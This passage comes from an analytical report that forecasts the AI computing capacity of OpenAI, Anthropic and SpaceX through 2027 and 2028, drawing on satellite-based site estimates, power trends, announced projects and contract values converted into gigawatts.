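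Fayetteville's capacity appears to have been misjudged rather than delayed, since Epoch AI's September data show no expansion there through mid-2027. Prometheus is harder to judge because the estimates have changed so much. The September data projected that it would reach 716 MW on October 1. The next day's update, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, put it at 471 MW and projected its full 1,022 MW for the third quarter of 2028.

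Epoch AI's estimates were still much more accurate than the owner's statements about Colossus 2. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the site had reached 1 GW, but Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI's satellite analysis found only about 350 MW of cooling. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts operational IT power that month even lower, at 239 MW, and has the next expansion starting in April.

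### Extrapolating the largest site

Some forecasters extend the trend in the largest site instead of projecting each site. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for IT power had doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), implying that computing per watt at the largest sites improved about 1.4-fold a year. Using the seven-month figure to forecast gigawatts would therefore greatly overestimate power by 2028.

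An older estimate has power growing more slowly. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled about every 13 months. The leader in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, needed 300 MW. They calculated that the leading system would need 9 GW in June 2030 if the trend continued.

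If power doubles every thirteen months from 300 MW, it reaches about 2.3 GW in May 2028, close to the 2,263 MW that Epoch AI projects for Fairwater Wisconsin that month. The match is partly luck, because the older figures may include some power for cooling. Epoch AI's trend, which doubles every ten months, predicts about twice as much. The sites Epoch AI projects for 2028 fit the thirteen-month trend much better, and a separate line fitted through the projected records rises only 1.5-fold a year.

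This is weak evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI fitted the ten-month trend to just six records, two of which were New Carlisle breaking its own record. When it varied the dates and power estimates to reflect their uncertainty, growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Its list for 2028 also can't include sites that nobody has started building, and SpaceX has taken a site from cleared land to hundreds of megawatts in under a year.

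In any case, a company can also grow by using more sites. Abilene provided only 11% of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025.

### SemiAnalysis and the 10 GW forecast for SpaceX

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it tries to identify projects earlier. It tracks data center leases, contracts with smaller cloud companies, construction starts and binding power agreements quarter by quarter. It follows more than 30 suppliers of turbines, engines and fuel cells as well, because a company that generates its own electricity has to order the equipment well before it can run the chips.

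In September 2025, for example, SemiAnalysis studied Colossus 2 by counting seven 35 MW turbines at a disused power plant serving the site, then examining the order book of Solaris, a company that rents out turbines. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's 1,700 MW of orders, or about 1,140 MW. Roughly 240 MW of that was at Colossus 1, and a joint venture between the companies was to own the other 900 MW. About 460 MW was in operation or under construction. Colossus 2 had yet to bring its first 239 MW online, but the orders suggested that much more capacity was coming.

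In August 2026, SemiAnalysis made a far bolder forecast. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) expected SpaceX to have 2 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW a year later. Musk had announced a "conservative" target of adding 6 to 8 GW in 2027.

SpaceX is roughly on course for the 2 GW. Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and a small site in Atlanta together have about 1.6 GW of IT power, including 340 MW at Colossus 1. At a PUE of 1.4, that is already 2.2 GW of facility power, but if SemiAnalysis meant 2 GW of IT power, SpaceX needs another 0.4 GW by the end of December.

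The first argument for the jump to 10 GW is construction speed. SpaceX's AI business built the first 300 MW of Colossus 1 in 122 days. Its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines (about 495 MW) in February 2026 to 69 (over 1.2 GW) in July. SemiAnalysis expected a new building nicknamed MiniHard to reach 450 to 500 MW about five months after its walls started going up.

Still, adding 8 GW in 2027 would take about 670 MW a month. Southaven's generating capacity grew by about 140 MW a month, so SpaceX would have to build nearly five times as fast. The 8 GW would fill about 17 buildings the size of MiniHard. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that SpaceX would need to search the whole country for land where permits are easy to get and gas is accessible, but thinks there are enough suitable sites.

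Electricity could be a problem even at the existing site. In mid-May 2026 Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that Colossus 2 had no utility power and ran entirely on turbines. Cleanview counted 59 turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. SemiAnalysis's July count had more turbines but less total capacity, so estimates based on counting turbines can evidently be wrong about their size. Mississippi's environmental regulator had approved 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW, but SpaceX had not yet installed any. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW of IT power, which would require about 1.5 GW of facility power even at a PUE of 1.2. Either SpaceX has found more electricity since July or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

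At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW would cost $400 billion. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to help with financing. It also expects customers to pay $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for capacity that SpaceX can deliver within three to five months. It thinks Microsoft could take 3 GW, because most of the 10 GW that Microsoft has contracted for in 2026 will arrive in late 2027 and 2028.

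SemiAnalysis writes that such prices would pay back the investment in less than a year, but its own numbers give 12 to 20 months, not counting running costs. That would still be a very good investment if the customers stayed. But SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation on 90 days' notice, and SemiAnalysis expects the same terms for Microsoft. Those terms make the deals easy for customers to sign but leave SpaceX with the risk that prices fall before it recovers its costs.

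Reaching 10 GW wouldn't necessarily make SpaceX the leading AI company. SemiAnalysis's revenue forecast assumes that SpaceX rents out half of the capacity it adds in 2027, which would leave about 4 GW of the new capacity, plus its share of Colossus 2, for its own AI work.

Outsiders can't check most of this because SemiAnalysis sells the full model and shares its list of suitable sites only with subscribers. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2025 that SemiAnalysis's data center model was not available for public analysis. The forecast may well draw on evidence that Epoch AI doesn't have, but the public evidence supports only a fraction of 10 GW. Epoch AI projects that the two Colossus sites will eventually reach a combined 1.9 GW.

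Construction starts are the best public test of the forecast. Colossus 2 took about 15 months from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power. At that pace, a new gigawatt site would have to break ground by about September 2026 to be ready at the end of 2027. Smaller sites and conversions of existing buildings could start later, but SpaceX would need many of them under way by early 2027.

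## From contracts and announcements to a company total

Satellite images show only sites where construction has started. Contracts and announcements also cover sites where it hasn't, so they are useful for forecasting 2028, but their headline figures add up to far more power than any company will be running in 2027. OpenAI's Stargate target is 10 GW by 2029, and two campuses the company announced in the summer of 2026 total 13.2 GW by themselves.

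Turning announcements into dated operational capacity takes five steps.

1. Count each gigawatt once. A chip maker, a cloud company and a landlord can all announce the same capacity. In November 2026, for example, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. A forecaster who has already counted all of OpenAI's AMD chips shouldn't add these. The 10 GW Stargate target also overlaps with the sites meant to fulfill it.
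2. Separate firm amounts from maximums. "Up to 5 GW" is compatible with 1 GW.
3. Check what the gigawatts measure. Some headlines give the size of a power plant, which is larger than the IT power it can support.
4. Assign each site to the company that will use it, and split shared sites.
5. Estimate when each part will open. A data center typically takes 18 to 36 months from groundbreaking, according to FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have*. Then allow for delays, including delays to the electricity supply.

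### OpenAI's announced sites

The largest announced project adds no capacity by the end of 2027. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building at a former uranium plant. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the first 800 MW should open in 2028 and that construction will run through 2032. The 10 GW in the title refers to new energy infrastructure for the site. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that would support 7.1 to 8.3 GW of IT power, or less if some of the generators are spares. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of data center capacity, so that figure better reflects how much of the project is firm.

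OpenAI's 3.2 GW campus in Georgia will probably also miss 2027. The company announced it in July 2026, and even if crews had broken ground that month, 18 months of construction would end in January 2028. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives the project's cost as $30 billion, but *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives it as $20 billion. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost $96 billion, so the announced sum probably leaves out most of the chips.

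Stargate Frontier, which the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, is much further along. Work was well under way in October 2026, and in November Texas raised the permitted capacity of the site's gas plant from 709 to 2,582 MW. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), a report for Cleanview, says the first permit covered less than half of what the campus needs, so the campus must need more than 1.4 GW.

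The new permit will probably matter more in 2028 than in 2027, because the original 709 MW could support about 0.5 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. If Frontier's first building opens around January 2027 and the campus then grows as fast as Abilene did, Frontier will have about 0.6 GW around January 2028. FutureSearch expected 0.2 to 0.5 GW.

Getting the permit in November may have spared the project a long wait. In September Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause data center permits, and Cleanview saw no approvals of gas plants for data centers for almost two months, according to *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19 and has promised a longer pause. Hinojosa says a governor can't stop data centers that already have permits, which protects Frontier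 but not later sites in Texas.

The table estimates how much IT power each project could add during 2027.

| Project | Headline size | Added in 2027 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 0.8 GW | 0 | All eight buildings should be running by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.3 GW | 0.6–1.4 GW | Steady growth until May 2028; the low figure assumes a three-month delay and gives Microsoft half |
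| Stargate New Mexico | 1.75 GW | 0–0.9 GW | Between none and half of the site opens before 2028 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.6 GW of generators | 0.2–0.6 GW | FutureSearch's low figure, and Abilene's pace |
| Milam County, Texas | Not given | 0.2–0.5 GW | FutureSearch's range |
| United Arab Emirates and Argentina | 1.1 GW | 0–0.3 GW | First 200 MW and 100 MW |
| TensorWave | 0.46 GW | 0–0.5 GW | Depends on when deliveries start |
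| Georgia | 3.2 GW | 0 | Announced too late |
| Ohio | 10 GW | 0 | First 800 MW due in 2028 |

The additions total 1.0 to 4.2 GW. Adding them to the 4.0 to 5.4 GW estimated from site counts for the end of 2026 gives 5.0 to 9.6 GW for the end of 2027. The low end would require nearly every project to go badly, and the high end would require nearly every project to go well, so around 7 or 8 GW is more likely.

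This total could be too high or too low. OpenAI has already paused or canceled Stargate projects in Britain and Norway, and local opposition has stalled one in Lordstown, Ohio. But the table also leaves out most of OpenAI's ordinary cloud contracts. Epoch AI's site count missed at least 0.77 GW of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, much of it probably in older or smaller data centers run by OpenAI's many suppliers. One cloud contract, with TensorWave, is for 457 MW, about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

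In May 2026, FutureSearch predicted that OpenAI would have only 2.2 GW at the end of 2027, but this forecast left out most of the company's existing fleet. It assumed that the Abilene site would reach 1.2 GW and added about 1 GW for other new sites. Abilene supplied only about 0.2 GW of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. Adding Abilene's growth of 0.6 GW and FutureSearch's 1 GW for other new sites to the whole fleet would have given 3.5 GW.

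The forecast also underestimated the time available for construction. It allowed 19 months for five new American sites, counting from an announcement in May 2026, but OpenAI had named Shackelford and Milam counties as sites in September 2025. FutureSearch noted that work at both had already begun.

### Forecasts for the whole company

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity has to grow 6.3-fold from 1.9 GW in two years, or 2.5-fold a year. Reaching 10 GW would take 2.3-fold growth a year.

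Either would be slower than the roughly threefold growth of 2024 and 2025 but would require much more construction. At 2.5-fold growth, OpenAI would have 4.8 GW at the end of 2026, well within the range estimated from site counts. It would then have to add 7.2 GW in 2027. The projects in the table supply at most 4.2 GW of that, so cloud contracts would have to provide at least 3 GW.

The gap would shrink if OpenAI's forecast counted facility power. At a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 12 GW of facility power is 8.6 to 10 GW of IT power, around the top of the range from named projects.

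OpenAI also raised the computing budget it presents to investors from $600bn in February 2026 to $856bn in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). This suggests that OpenAI is unlikely to lack ambition, but money committed in 2026 can take years to become operational capacity, as in Ohio.

The best-known outside forecast for the end of 2026 comes from the founder of SemiAnalysis, interviewed early that year in the podcast episode *Dylan Patel*. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 GW at the time. He expected Anthropic to reach 5 or 6 GW by December, including capacity that cloud companies use to serve its models, and OpenAI to have slightly more.

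OpenAI's spending supports that forecast for the company. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If growth was steady, it averaged 1.25 GW and paid about $13 billion per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt for one year). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the same price, that would buy an average of 3.8 GW, or about 5.8 GW by the end of the year if growth is steady again.

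That is probably a little high, because Epoch AI found that chip rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. If this raised OpenAI's average price by half as much, the company would end the year with 4.8 GW.

### Turning dollars into gigawatts

Many contracts have a published value but no published size. Dividing the value by the price of a gigawatt-year, then by the number of years, gives the size in gigawatts. The result depends heavily on the gigawatt-year price and the number of years used.

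Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's $250 billion contract with OpenAI, signed in October 2025, covers about 7 GW. They put the cost of renting current Nvidia systems at around $12 billion per gigawatt-year. At that price, $250 billion would pay for 7 GW for three years or 4.2 GW for five. They also write that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 billion per gigawatt-year, which lowers the five-year figure to 3.6 GW. A constant 7 GW seems too high, since Patel says that OpenAI has signed the vast majority of its computing on five-year deals.

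A gradual buildup fits better. Capacity that rises steadily from zero to 7 GW over five years averages 3.5 GW and costs $245 billion in total at $14 billion per gigawatt-year. But on that schedule, OpenAI would have only about 3 GW under the contract at the end of 2027 and would not reach 7 GW until late 2030.

The price per gigawatt-year varies with the type of chip and the urgency of the order. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's chips and cloud services, according to Fortune (2026), in a deal that provides up to 5 GW. That works out to $2 billion per gigawatt-year, a sixth of the price of Nvidia systems. Amazon's chips are cheaper, but most of the difference is probably because $100 billion is the minimum spending and 5 GW is the maximum capacity, which Amazon will take years to deliver. SemiAnalysis estimates that SpaceX, which can deliver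 within months, could charge up to $50 billion per gigawatt-year.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic is OpenAI's closest rival for the lead. Its two largest deals measured in gigawatts are Amazon's, for 5 GW, and one for about 3.5 GW of Google's chips, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 through 2031, according to InterCapital. If the Google chips arrive evenly over those five years, only about 0.7 GW will be running at the end of 2027. Amazon was aiming to bring 1 GW of its own chips online for Anthropic in 2026.

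The SpaceX capacity is available sooner but could also disappear sooner, because either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. A later agreement raises the total to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). At $30 to $50 billion per gigawatt-year, that pays for 0.7 to 1.2 GW. At the usual $12 billion, it would pay for 3.1 GW, nearly twice what SpaceX had in late November.

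Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers because the capacity is so expensive. Either Anthropic or SpaceX could end the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May, so forecasts for the end of 2027 should include a version without that capacity.

Anthropic's deal with AMD depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Lambda, another smaller cloud company, fails to secure its lease, $34.9 billion of its contract ends.

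Anthropic's prospectus gives dollar amounts for most of this. Forlini reports commitments of $542 to $567 billion, made up of a $417 billion deal with various providers and another $125 to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion during 2026, although Forlini writes that it signed the deal on December 31, 2025. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing shows $54.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of 2025 and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. Even if none of that overlaps, it comes to $104.8 billion, about a quarter of $417 billion. December 31 may be the date of the balance sheet.

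The mistake would matter in a forecast, because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. What it bought in December 2025 should be running by mid-2027, but purchases made in October 2026 could arrive as late as April 2028.

Other totals from the same prospectus differ because they cover different kinds of commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the overall total was $900.9 billion by November 10, but only $70.7 billion of it was due in the year to September 2027, and some payments continue until 2045. The payments due each year are much more useful for a forecast than the total.

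Anthropic's recent spending suggests that Patel's estimate of 5 to 6 GW for the end of 2026 is too high. In the third quarter the company spent $9.9 billion on computing, including $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity.

1. The other $4.9 billion is $19.5 billion a year. Anthropic probably pays less per gigawatt than OpenAI. It was spending about $12 billion a year in early 2026 and had an estimated 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which implies at most $8.6 billion per gigawatt-year if that estimate is right. Prices from $8.6 to $13 billion give 1.5 to 2.3 GW.
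2. The short-term capacity costs $20 billion a year. At SpaceX's prices, that is 0.4 to 0.7 GW.
3. Together they make about 2 to 3 GW on average during the quarter.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's firm long-term commitments come to $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. By the same method, this buys 3.5 to 5.3 GW, and adding SpaceX would bring the total to 4.3 to 6.6 GW. That is an average for a year whose midpoint is the end of March 2027, so Anthropic would have less at the end of December 2026, about 3 to 5 GW. The payments are minimums, so Anthropic may buy more. OpenAI is still more likely to be ahead at the end of 2026, though the ranges overlap.

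### How long the two companies can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of that computing. In Epoch AI's example, the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry.

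This limit probably won't decide the outcome in 2027. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic each grew from their 2025 levels to 5 or 6 GW, together they would add 6.7 to 8.7 GW, or 34–44% of that. Reaching 12 GW each at the end of 2027 would take another 12 to 14 GW, or 36–42% of the 33 GW of worldwide additions that Dean's model projects for that year. The industry could supply that much, but it would be a very large share for two companies while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX are also expanding.

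A third year of 2.5-fold growth would be much harder. The two companies would grow from 24 to 60 GW in 2028, taking 36 of the 44 GW that the extension of Dean's model adds. Dean's low wattages may understate the industry's growth in power, but even if the world added 60 GW, the two companies would need 60% of that.

Spending would also have to grow faster. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer increase their share of the world's AI computing, quadrupling their computing every year would require worldwide investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.
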